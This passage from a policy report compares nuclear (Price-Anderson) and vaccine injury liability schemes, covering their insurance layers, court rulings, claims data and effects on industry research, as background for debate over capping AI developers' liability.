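| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $1.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
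| Surcharge on owners | None | $0.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | None | None |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | None | $83.7 billion |
| *Cost to owners per participating reactor* | *$15.8 million* | *$165.9 million* |

In the $2 billion case, damages exceed the site's insurance by $1.5 billion. Divided among 95 reactors, that is $15.8 million each, which is below the annual limit, so the owners could pay it all within a year. Victims recover in full, and the company whose reactor failed pays the same $15.8 million per reactor as its competitors, although it also has to clean up the wrecked plant.

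In the $100 billion case, the insurance, pool and surcharge cover $16.3 billion, about 16 percent of the loss. Insurers and owners could pay out roughly $2.4 billion before they needed court approval to spend more. The rest of the $16.3 billion would arrive over several years unless Congress advanced it, and the plan would have to reserve some of it for illnesses that had not yet appeared. Neither the operator, its suppliers, the other owners nor the government would owe the remaining $83.7 billion.

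### What the government still owes

The Price-Anderson Act does not require the government to indemnify owners of large reactors. Its indemnity clause applies only to reactors for which the commission requires less than $560 million of private protection, and a large reactor needs about $16 billion. Above the liability cap, the act removes the owner's liability without requiring anyone else to pay. The draft report that Hanson approved also concludes that the federal obligation for large operating reactors has effectively not existed since 1982. The Congressional Research Service, however, writes that the commission indemnifies reactor owners against damage awards above the cap, and others describe the government as the insurer of the top layer.

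Above the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further relief, a commitment it made in 1975 and expanded in 1988. After an accident likely to exceed the cap, the commission must survey the damage and report on its causes. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, one or more compensation plans, and suggested funding sources, which can include a tax on the nuclear industry. Special procedures prevent a Senate committee from simply shelving a plan.

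The stated goal is "full and prompt compensation", but the law sets no amount, identifies no source of funds and cannot make a future Congress vote for a plan. It is in effect an implicit bailout with a written procedure. The promise might still put strong political pressure on Congress, which would have to explain why it had abandoned tens of thousands of evacuees.

CSIS says the government backs both the insurance and the premiums, and it is right about the premiums. The commission must guarantee or reinsure the money if some owners cannot pay in time. If the owners of ten reactors went bankrupt after the $100 billion accident, the government could have to pay about $1.6 billion. It could try to recover this through liens on the plants and their revenue, and could have the companies' licenses revoked, but a bankrupt company's closed reactor may be worth little.

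The 1957 arrangement also still applies to small reactors. Below 100 megawatts, an owner pays no retrospective premiums and needs private insurance of only $4.5 million to $74 million, depending on the reactor's size and the surrounding population. The government pays damages above that, up to a combined total of $560 million. NuScale, an American reactor designer, plans to put up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool, and one $74 million policy could cover all six. If such a plant caused a $2 billion accident, its insurers would pay $74 million and the government $486 million, leaving victims with $1.44 billion in losses. For university reactors, the government covers up to $500 million in damages after the first $250,000.

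The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned reactors below the 100-megawatt threshold, including an 80-megawatt X-energy reactor in Texas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied options for requiring more insurance for reactors this small. If it does not change the rules, federal liability will return as these reactors open, because Congress set the threshold for an industry that was building large reactors.

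Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one site count as a single reactor when owners calculate their retrospective premiums, provided that their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with nearly $1 billion if each unit counted separately.

### The contractors whom the government does insure

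The statute requires the Energy Department to indemnify the private contractors that operate its nuclear sites, so the government is still the insurer there. Congress set the amount at $10 billion per accident in 2005, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $16.6 billion by 2023. The department may ask a contractor to carry some insurance, but it can also cover the entire liability itself, in which case taxpayers pay from the first dollar. The limit for accidents abroad is $2 billion, up from $500 million before the 2024 renewal. Liability also ends at these limits, and any further compensation depends on Congress.

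The department can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, although a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee under the contract. Directors and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

In a report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2023) defended the indemnity as cost-effective and argued that no adequate alternative exists. The department has a stake in the indemnity because it has to persuade companies to work at its sites. The indemnity is also easier to justify for these contractors than for a private power company, because the government owns the sites and decides what happens there, and contractors who had to buy their own insurance would probably add the premiums to the government's bill.

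### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The largest American test of the system came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and they sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. Courts resolved the last of the lawsuits in 2003.

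The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. This was well within the plant's private insurance, so neither the industry pool nor the government paid anything toward these claims. The accident is good evidence that private insurers can get emergency money to evacuees quickly, but not of how well retrospective premiums work. Reactor owners have never had to pay those premiums because no accident has exceeded the private insurance layer since the Act began.

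Liability claims were also a small part of the cost. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid. Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the plant itself. After the accident, the commission began requiring separate insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged site. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

In 2011, a tsunami led to releases from three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The draft report that Hanson approved puts the total at more than $200 billion, but it compares that figure with the cleanup cost at Three Mile Island, so the total probably includes work on the plant itself, which the Price-Anderson layers would not cover. The $90 billion figure is therefore the better comparison with the American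 cap, and it is more than five times as large.

A disaster at three American reactors would make more money available than the $16.3 billion for an accident at one. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion, one site's private insurance plus three full rounds of retrospective premiums. This assumes the law would treat the radioactive releases as three separate incidents, even if one flood caused them all. Owners would owe close to $500 million for each reactor they own, and the total would still cover only about half of the $90 billion.

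The commission considers such an accident much less likely in the United States, partly because of safety measures it imposed after 2011. The 2021 draft puts the probability of a core damage accident at 5 percent over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Such an accident need not lead to a large release, and the one at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The draft still accepts that damages from a rare, severe accident could exceed the available money, and relies on Congress for the rest.

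### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

In 1973, two organizations and 40 people who lived near reactors that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. The district judge ruled for them. He held that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that it encouraged carelessness, and that victims got nothing in exchange for giving up full damages. He also held that the cap unfairly placed the cost of nuclear power on the people an accident would injure.

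The Supreme Court reversed him in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (1978). Burger, writing for the majority, treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless the challenger shows that the legislature acted arbitrarily and irrationally. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and a limit on liability was a rational way to attract them. Burger conceded that any figure would be arbitrary to some extent. He thought $560 million acceptable because an accident above it was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

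The evidence that gave the neighbors the right to sue also helped to defeat them. They had to show that the Act harmed them, and they did so by establishing that Duke Power would probably not have finished its plants without the Act. That finding rested largely on the industry's testimony from the 1950s and 1970s, and the Court relied on the same record to conclude that the cap served its purpose.

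Burger rejected the claim that the cap would encourage carelessness, pointing out that it did not weaken the licensing review every reactor had to pass. He added that the utility would suffer perhaps the largest loss in an accident and might go bankrupt. In exchange for the cap, victims received an assured fund of $560 million, the waiver of defenses and the commitment from Congress. The Court rejected the neighbors' argument that they would do as well without the Act.

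Three justices agreed with the outcome but thought the courts should not have heard the case in its existing form. The other six upheld the Act, which settled the question for nuclear power. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) suggested that the result might matter less than what would have followed if the Court had struck down the Act.

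The same reasoning would support a cap on AI liability much less strongly if the cap came without licensing or a guaranteed fund. Illinois's SB 3444 has neither. It might still survive a challenge under the federal Constitution, because the test for economic regulation is lenient and the Court did not decide whether due process requires any substitute for the right to sue. State constitutions can be stricter.

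## Tracing who pays for a vaccine injury in the United States

Eight years after the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear cap, Congress passed a vaccine law with a much clearer exchange. People with a covered injury give up most of their right to sue the manufacturer and gain access to a no-fault fund. The vaccine program also has a much longer claims record than the nuclear scheme. It has decided 26,670 claims since 1988, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a monthly report from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the program.

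### The whooping cough lawsuits

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many American parents came to fear the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Some blamed it for seizures and brain damage. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, attributes part of the alarm to sensationalized television programs about injured children.

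Product liability suits against DTP vaccine manufacturers rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court's account in a 2011 case. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. KFF reports that the companies that still made vaccines raised their prices as legal costs grew.

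Lederle's figure was its own estimate of what it might owe, not what courts had ordered it to pay, and the company stood to gain from a law that limited its liability. Better evidence is that two vaccine manufacturers had left the market in the 1980s, and the country depended on one company for a routine childhood vaccine. In the 1950s, utilities and parts makers had only told Congress that they would stay out of nuclear power.

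Many of the injury claims were weak, though. The program that replaced the lawsuits has received 3,986 petitions over DTP. It has paid 1,274 and dismissed 2,711, even though claimants did not have to prove negligence. In court, a manufacturer would have had to pay lawyers to fight the weak claims and might still have lost some of them before a jury.

President Reagan signed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986. The Act created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began work in October 1988. It also created a national system for reporting suspected side effects (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

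### A claim, step by step

An injured person, or a parent acting for a child, files a petition in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. HRSA's medical staff review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. Until the program rules, the claimant generally cannot sue the manufacturer, or the doctor or nurse who gave the vaccine, for more than $1,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Claimants usually have three years from the first symptom to file.

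The next step is to connect the injury to the vaccine. A federal regulation called the Vaccine Injury Table covers 16 vaccines, lists 14 kinds of injury, and sets a period in which the first symptom must appear. For certain vaccines, the period is four hours for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and 72 hours for encephalopathy (a brain disorder). If the claimant's injury fits the Table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must pay unless it can prove another cause.

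People whose injuries are not on the Vaccine Injury Table must prove that the vaccine caused them. For example, transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, is not on the Table for flu vaccine. Someone who develops it after a flu shot must offer a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause it, a logical sequence of events showing that it did, and a plausible interval between the shot and the illness. Lawyers call these the Althen factors, after a court decision. The claimant only has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. A no-fault fund for AI would need its own version of the Table, and there would be far less evidence for building it.

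A special master decides the petition. Special masters are court officers who work much like judges, without a jury, and can rule on the written record alone. The law allows only eight. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the program has paid 11,050. The government settled 6,506 of these without accepting that the vaccine was to blame, conceded 4,010, and lost only 534 by court decision.

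Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. The same figure limits only payments for pain and suffering in injury cases, although KFF describes it as a limit on compensation for injuries. A child who needs decades of care can therefore receive much more. The average award in fiscal 1998 was about $780,000.

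The program also pays the claimant's lawyer, and it can do so even when the claim fails if the claimant filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis. The lawyer may not charge the client anything, and so cannot take a third of the award as many lawyers do in ordinary injury cases.

Once the case is over, the claimant must either accept the judgment, taking any award and giving up the right to sue, or give up the award and sue the manufacturer. A claimant can also appeal to a judge of the Court of Federal Claims and then to a federal appeals court. If the special master has not ruled within 240 days, the claimant can leave the program and sue.

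### The tax on each dose

A 75-cent excise tax on each dose of a covered vaccine funds the awards. For a combined vaccine, the tax applies once for each disease it prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. Manufacturers can pass the tax on to insurers, families and public vaccination programs through higher prices.

The tax goes into a trust fund that held $4.66 billion on September 30, 2025. In the year to that date, according to KFF, the fund received $131 million from the tax, $169 million in interest and $63 million in refunds, and it spent $314 million. Without the interest, the fund would have shrunk, but the balance would cover almost 15 years of spending at that rate even if no more money came in.

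Claimants received $143 million of that year's spending and lawyers received $64 million, or about 31 percent of what the program paid out on claims, up from 9 percent ten years earlier. Awards have become smaller since the program began to handle many shoulder injuries from badly placed shots, and a small claim can require nearly as much legal work as a large one. HRSA puts the program's total compensation at $5.6 billion, but that figure includes about $650 million for lawyers. People with injuries have received $5.0 billion.

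The tax doesn't vary with risk. Flu vaccines made up 48 percent of the doses distributed between 2006 and 2024 but 75 percent of the petitions the program paid. Yet the tax on a flu shot is no higher than on any other vaccine against a single disease. A manufacturer pays nothing extra when its vaccine injures someone, whereas a reactor owner whose plant fails at least loses the plant.

### What manufacturers still have to answer for

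A claimant who leaves the program to sue can bring fewer kinds of claims than in other product cases. *42 U.S.C. § 300aa-22* frees manufacturers from liability for side effects that "were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and accompanied by proper directions and warnings. Claimants can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning.

A claim that a vaccine's warnings were inadequate is hard to win. Courts presume the warnings were adequate if the manufacturer followed federal drug regulations. A claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing misconduct such as fraud on regulators, or by proving with clear and convincing evidence that the company failed to take due care. The manufacturer also has no duty to warn the patient directly, because doctors are expected to pass warnings on. If a case goes to trial, the court considers liability, ordinary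 damages and punitive damages in separate stages.

The Act does not mention a third kind of claim, that the vaccine's design was defective because the company could have sold a safer version. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide what that omission meant.

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day and had more than 100 over the next month. Her parents filed a petition in 1995. A special master denied it but awarded them $126,800 for legal fees and costs. They rejected the judgment and in 2005 sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, claiming the vaccine was defectively designed.

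According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), the Court had to decide whether the Act blocked every design claim or only those in which the manufacturer could show that no alternative design would have avoided the side effect. The answer depended on the meaning of "unavoidable".

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, chose the broader protection. He reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a given side effect, so "unavoidable" would have no meaning if juries could question the design. He also noted that product law recognizes three kinds of defect (manufacture, warnings and design) and the Act names only two. The omission therefore seemed to be "by deliberate choice, not inadvertence" (Court's summary, quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2011). If the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings, any remaining side effects "are deemed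 to have been unavoidable" (opinion, quoted in Courthouse News).

Scalia also relied on the Act's purpose. Congress wanted manufacturers to return to the market, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had to pay a new tax and could still face design suits. Justice Stephen Breyer found the text less clear than Scalia did but joined the majority, partly because of a House committee report and the views of federal health officials.

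Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. She read "unavoidable" as product law had used it, to describe products that nobody could make safer without losing their benefits. On that reading, a manufacturer must show that its product fits this description to receive the protection. Sotomayor also pointed out that regulators license vaccines as safe and effective without requiring the safest design available. If families could not bring design claims, she wrote, nobody would ensure that manufacturers kept up with advances in science.

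Scalia's practical point was strong, because almost any injured claimant can allege that a better design was possible, and allowing such suits would have reopened much of the litigation that the Act was meant to end. The ruling probably barred thousands of claims by parents who blamed vaccines for autism, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. But Sotomayor identified a real gap, because neither the flat tax nor a lawsuit penalizes a company for keeping an outdated design. Studies of vaccine research after 1986 help show how much that gap has mattered.

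### Emergency vaccines under the 2005 law

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, gives manufacturers wider protection. Congress passed it in 2005, after the anthrax mailings and during fears of a flu pandemic, because companies might refuse to make emergency products if they faced large claims. When the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration covering a threat, companies that make or distribute the listed vaccines, drugs and devices, and people who administer them, become immune from suit. The sole exception is death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, according to the Congressional Research Service.

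The PREP Act also created a separate countermeasures program, which covers COVID-19 vaccines. The program pays for serious injuries with money that Congress appropriates each year, so taxpayers, not vaccine buyers, fund it.

| | Vaccine program | Countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on vaccines | Annual appropriations |
| Time to file | Usually three years from first symptom | One year from vaccination or other use |
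| Who decides | Special master, with appeal to judges | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Proof of cause | Presumed for Table injuries, otherwise more likely than not | Evidence of direct cause, with injury tables for only a few threats |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Program usually pays | Claimant pays |
| Later suit against the manufacturer | Possible over manufacture or warnings | Only for willful misconduct |
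| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 | 149 |
| Paid to claimants | $5.0 billion | More than $13 million |

*Figures for the vaccine program run to August 1, 2026, and claims for the countermeasures program to June 1, 2026. The $13 million comes from KFF's brief of May 2026.*

Suppose a vaccine injures a woman's nerves. In this invented example, she has $5,000 of medical bills that insurance does not cover, $15,000 of lost earnings, and pain that a special master would value at $60,000. If it was a flu shot and she proves her case, the vaccine program pays her $80,000 and pays her lawyer separately. If it was a COVID-19 shot, she can receive at most $20,000 and has to pay any lawyer herself. In both cases, the manufacturer owes her nothing.

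The countermeasures program was built for small emergencies. It received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. By February 2023, people had filed 8,067 claims over COVID-19 vaccines, and the program had not yet paid any claim involving a COVID-19 product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023).

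The program has since decided claims faster, but not more often in claimants' favor. By June 2024 it had decided 3,483 claims and found 92 eligible. The June 2026 figures in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) imply about 4,500 more decisions, of which only 57, or 1.3 percent, found the claim eligible.

Some claimants missed the one-year deadline or did not send the required medical records, and widespread alarm about the vaccines probably produced many weak claims, so that rate doesn't show that reviewers wrongly reject nearly everyone. But the short deadline, the demand for direct proof and the lack of paid lawyers would defeat some valid claims. Nobody outside the department can tell how many, because it does not publish its reasons and no court reviews them.

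Of the 81 payments KFF examined, 60 were under $10,000, while one, for a clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine, was $5.9 million. Survivors can receive more from the countermeasures program than from the vaccine program. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026), a post on The Vaccine Court, a blog critical of both programs, reports a death benefit of $370,376, nearly 50% more than the vaccine program's $250,000. The countermeasures program bases its amount on the federal benefit for public safety officers killed on duty.

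The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but the HHS declaration that provides liability immunity for COVID-19 products runs to December 31, 2029. KFF counted ten such declarations in effect in mid-May 2026, for threats such as anthrax and Ebola, and HHS (2026) published another later that month for Andes virus, which is spread by rodents.

### Changes since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025, so he is now the respondent to every vaccine injury petition. He can also change the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation. In July 2025 he called the vaccine injury compensation program broken and promised to fix it, and in September he suggested he might add symptoms associated with autism to the Table.

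Kennedy has not yet made those additions, but he now has more influence over the process. In January 2026 he removed four members of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, which reviews proposed changes to the Table, according to *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* in The Defender, a vaccine-critical outlet. The article covers a petition from the Informed Consent Action Network, which wants more injuries on the Table and threatens to sue if Kennedy does not act. Unless he considers the petition frivolous, he must send it to the commission and later either propose a rule or publish his reasons for refusing.

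In May 2026 a woman whose COVID-19 vaccine claim had failed sued to make the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) create an injury table for the countermeasures program. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported that the department then announced plans to propose a table for COVID-19 products in November and accept public comments until January 2027. The table would presumably help people with myocarditis, a heart inflammation that is a rare but established risk of the vaccines, particularly in young men.

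In October the department also announced a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for suspected vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report side effects (Alvarado 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better reports could help researchers detect rare injuries. But paying for reports will also increase their number, so a higher count would not by itself show that vaccines had become more dangerous.

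The vaccine program can cover a new vaccine without any new decision on the Table. Regulators approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for adults over 50 in August 2026. According to The Vaccine Court's *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026), the program already covers it because the Table refers to seasonal flu vaccines as a group. Any law that protects a broad category of products can likewise extend to technologies its sponsors never examined.

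H.R. 4388 would repeal both the PREP Act's immunity and its compensation program, according to Congress Docket's *To repeal sections 319F-3 and 319F-4 of the Public Health Service Act*. An earlier bill, last introduced in the 2022–2023 session, would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the older National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, raised that program's limits and added special masters, but it did not advance.

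### Delay, disputed causes and old limits

Congress meant the vaccine program to be quick, but a decision takes two to three years on average. Petitions rose 62 percent between fiscal 2015 and 2025, to 1,301, while the number of special masters stayed at eight. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, which would take over two and a half years to resolve at the current pace. Claimants may leave the program and sue after 240 days, but this does little for someone whose only complaint is a vaccine's design. More special masters would shorten the wait, and the trust fund could probably afford them.

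Causation is harder to fix. Critics who think the program pays too few people want a longer Table. Others worry that the public will take each award as proof of harm, though the government concedes only about a third of the cases it pays. The program seems to have become more generous. KFF calculates that it paid 28 percent of the claims it decided in fiscal 2006–2015 and 77 percent in the following decade. The increase is partly because the special masters dismissed thousands of autism petitions in 2011 and 2012, after a long inquiry had found no evidence that vaccines cause autism. Excluding those two years, the program paid about 49 percent of claims in the earlier decade.

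Defenders of the program can point out that a presumption lets people collect compensation when the science cannot settle an individual case, and that the cost is spread over billions of doses. The program paid about two petitions (HRSA rounds this to one) for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. A presumption works well when the science supports a link between the vaccine and the injury, and doubt remains only about the individual case. Shoulder injuries meet that test better than autism does, but their place on the Table has also depended on politics. The department added them in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and then rescinded the rule.

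The $250,000 limits have not changed since the program began. If Congress had linked them to consumer prices, they would now be about $700,000. Families of people who died lose the most from this, because medical costs and lost earnings do not add to their award as they do for a living claimant. A higher limit need not threaten the fund. If, hypothetically, 100 people a year reached the limit, raising it to $700,000 would cost at most $45 million, slightly less than the fund's surplus in fiscal 2025.

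A large expansion of the Vaccine Injury Table could exhaust the fund. If awards for a newly listed condition averaged $780,000, as awards did in 1998, about 6,000 of them would use up the whole $4.66 billion. The health secretary can add an injury by regulation after expert review and public comment, although opponents can challenge the change in court. But only Congress can raise the tax that finances the fund.

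## Checking whether the protection made the industries grow

An industry can grow after a law passes for reasons unrelated to the law, and it can shrink even though the law is helping it. American utilities had 110 reactors running by 1996, and drug companies still sell childhood vaccines 40 years after Congress created the injury program. Supporters of a liability cap for AI can cite both facts, but neither fact alone shows that the protection worked.

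A fair test compares what happened with what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe the second, so economists estimate it from a similar group that the law did not affect. Suppose companies started 10 trials of protected vaccines per year before a law and 30 per year after it, while trials of unprotected vaccines rose from 10 to 18 per year. The unprotected group suggests that 8 of the 20 extra trials would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is 12 trials per year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law and that nothing else changed for the protected group alone.

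Nobody can compare protected and unprotected commercial power reactors in the United States, because the Price-Anderson Act covered all of them. The evidence on whether the protection made the industry grow consists of what companies said, what they ordered, and what happened in other countries.

### What utilities said and what they ordered

The utilities and parts makers who asked Congress for a liability cap in the 1950s stood to gain from one, and once Congress granted it, nobody could find out whether they would have stayed out of nuclear power without it. The shortage of private insurance did support their case. The Duke Power ruling adds little evidence, since it relied on the same kind of industry testimony.

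Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, nearly a decade after the Price-Anderson Act. By then, General Electric and Westinghouse had begun selling complete plants at a fixed price, and the federal government had spent years paying for reactor research and demonstration plants. The Act may have been necessary for those orders, but it did not produce them by itself.

Orders then collapsed while the protection remained in force. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978 and ordered no more for about 30 years. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, construction costs and interest rates had risen, and regulators had added requirements after Three Mile Island. The number of operating reactors kept rising into the 1990s only because companies were finishing plants from earlier orders. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in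 Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024 with the help of federal loan guarantees.

The collapse shows that limited liability could not keep a product selling once it had become too expensive. The Act may still have been useful, because a cap can be necessary without being enough. The period from the end of 2003 to August 2005, when the government could not extend coverage to new reactors, does not test the Act's effect, because no utility was ready to order one even with coverage.

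### Reactors in countries without a cap

Other countries offer a better comparison, because some put no limit on what an operator owes. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set the pattern for much of Europe and several countries elsewhere. Both treaties make the operator strictly liable, require it to hold insurance or other security, and direct all claims to it, so victims cannot sue the supplier of a faulty part. Member countries may cap the operator's liability. France built its large fleet of reactors under the Paris rules with a low cap, but the state owned its utility and would have had to deal with a disaster in any case.

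Japan provides the best evidence that a cap is unnecessary, although its law protects the nuclear industry in other ways. Since the early 1960s, the law has made operators liable without limit, and utilities went on to open more than 50 reactors before the Fukushima accident. But it also shields suppliers, excuses the operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, and allows the government to help when damages exceed the required insurance. After Fukushima, the government provided the money the plant's owner needed to keep paying victims, and arranged to recover much of it from the owner and other utilities over time. A utility that expected such help had less to fear from unlimited liability.

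Germany and Switzerland also have unlimited liability, but they are weaker examples. Switzerland removed its limit in 1984 and Germany in 1985, after companies had started building every power reactor that either country would complete. Operators in both countries kept running their plants for decades without a cap, but it is easier to keep a finished plant open than to risk money on a new one.

All these countries protected suppliers and made operators carry insurance, but only some capped operators' liability. Companies built reactors with and without a cap, so the foreign record supports channeling claims to the operator better than it supports limiting what the operator owes.

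### Clinical trials after the vaccine law

Vaccines allow a proper comparison because the 1986 law covered only some of them. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein examined three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. The first was the injury program, which protected makers of vaccines against pertussis, polio, diphtheria, tetanus, measles, mumps and rubella. The second was federal health officials' 1991 recommendation that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B. The third was the 1993 start of flu shot coverage under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

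Finkelstein counted the vaccine trials in humans that companies started each year from 1983 to 1999. She compared the six affected disease groups with 26 diseases that none of the policies touched, such as malaria and chickenpox. Her basic equation, in words, was:

new trials = disease effect + year effect + β × (policy in force) + error

The disease effect removes lasting differences between diseases, and the year effect removes changes common to all vaccines. The remaining difference, β, is the number of extra trials per year for an affected disease once its policy is in force.

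She estimated that the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each affected disease, about 2.5 times the earlier average of 0.5. The estimate changed little when she restricted the comparison to diseases that already had a vaccine, or to those that the Institute of Medicine had judged technically promising. Seven or more years after a policy began, regulators were also approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease. She found no increase before the policies started, which makes it unlikely that companies had won protection for products they were about to launch.

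She found no detectable increase in animal testing or patents, although her data on those stages were poorer. Almost all of the extra trials in the first three years came from companies that already sold vaccines. These companies probably had set aside projects that became worth testing once the expected profit rose, so the policies seem to have brought existing research into trials more than they encouraged new research.

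### Separating the liability change from the rest

Her headline estimate averages three policies, and only one of them concerned liability. The yearly counts in the paper allow a rough separation.

| Vaccines against | Trials per year, 1983–1986 | Trials per year, 1987–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.2 |
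| *Average of 26 unaffected diseases* | *0.09* | *0.35* |

*New clinical trials per year, calculated from the yearly counts in Finkelstein's paper. The four groups at the top are those covered by the injury program.*

The four protected groups gained about 1.1 trials a year on average, about 0.8 more than the unaffected diseases, which gained about 0.3. The same subtraction gives about 1.7 for hepatitis B and for flu, where the policy enlarged the market without changing liability. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few diseases, but they suggest that companies responded about twice as strongly to more customers as to fewer lawsuits.

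The whole gain came from two rows, pertussis and diphtheria-tetanus, and a trial of a combined vaccine against all three diseases is counted in both. The polio and measles, mumps and rubella vaccines received the same legal protection but showed no gain relative to the unaffected diseases.

The pertussis vaccine was at the center of the lawsuits, so liability relief should have mattered most there, and the pattern fits the view that liability had been holding companies back. But the lawsuits also gave companies a reason to look for a vaccine with fewer side effects, and Japan had been using an acellular pertussis vaccine, made from purified parts of the bacterium, since 1981. Finkelstein's comparison diseases cannot correct for an advance that affected only one vaccine.

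The data also begin in 1983, when lawsuits were already climbing. If the lawsuits depressed pertussis research in those first years, some of the later rise was a return to normal. A liability cap could not produce such a recovery in an industry that has not yet faced a wave of lawsuits.

Companies introduced acellular pertussis vaccines in the United States during the 1990s, when the protection was already in force. This is some evidence against Justice Sotomayor's worry that protected manufacturers would keep outdated designs. Demand from doctors and parents for a safer vaccine was apparently enough to prompt the change without much pressure from the courts.

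### Whether the extra research was worth having

The additional trials were not necessarily a benefit, because good vaccines already existed for three of the four protected groups and companies were mostly competing for one another's customers. Finkelstein concluded that most of the research spending the injury program prompted was probably socially wasteful, at about $20 million a year for each disease. For hepatitis B and flu, she calculated that each extra dollar of expected annual sales led to about six cents of research. She could not make the same calculation for the injury program because there was little evidence of how much it saved manufacturers.

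The better argument for the program is that it kept companies making the vaccines they already had. Finkelstein left this effect out of her calculations because nobody could say how far vaccination would have fallen without the law. But childhood vaccination is so valuable that even a very small effect on supply would outweigh the wasted research.

The number of manufacturers is a poor measure of the protection's effect. Two of the three companies making the DTP vaccine had left the market before Congress acted. By the late 1990s, four companies were selling the acellular version in the United States, but two of them had stopped by 2001 and shortages followed, although the legal protection had not changed. The policies Finkelstein studied seem to have attracted newcomers to vaccine research. Seven or more years after a policy began, companies with no vaccine on the market accounted for more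 of the extra trials than established companies.

The case for the vaccine program depends on the product as well as the law, because vaccination also protects people who never receive the shot. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws on vaccine and nuclear schemes for ideas about compensating AI harms across borders, but questions whether public money should underwrite private risk where the technology does not clearly produce a public good. Before applying the vaccine argument to AI, a legislator would have to identify which AI services similarly benefit people who don't use them.

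### The five cents of polymer that cost $40 million

Both laws reduced liability. A sudden increase in liability provides a cleaner test, and American makers of medical implants faced one in 1990.

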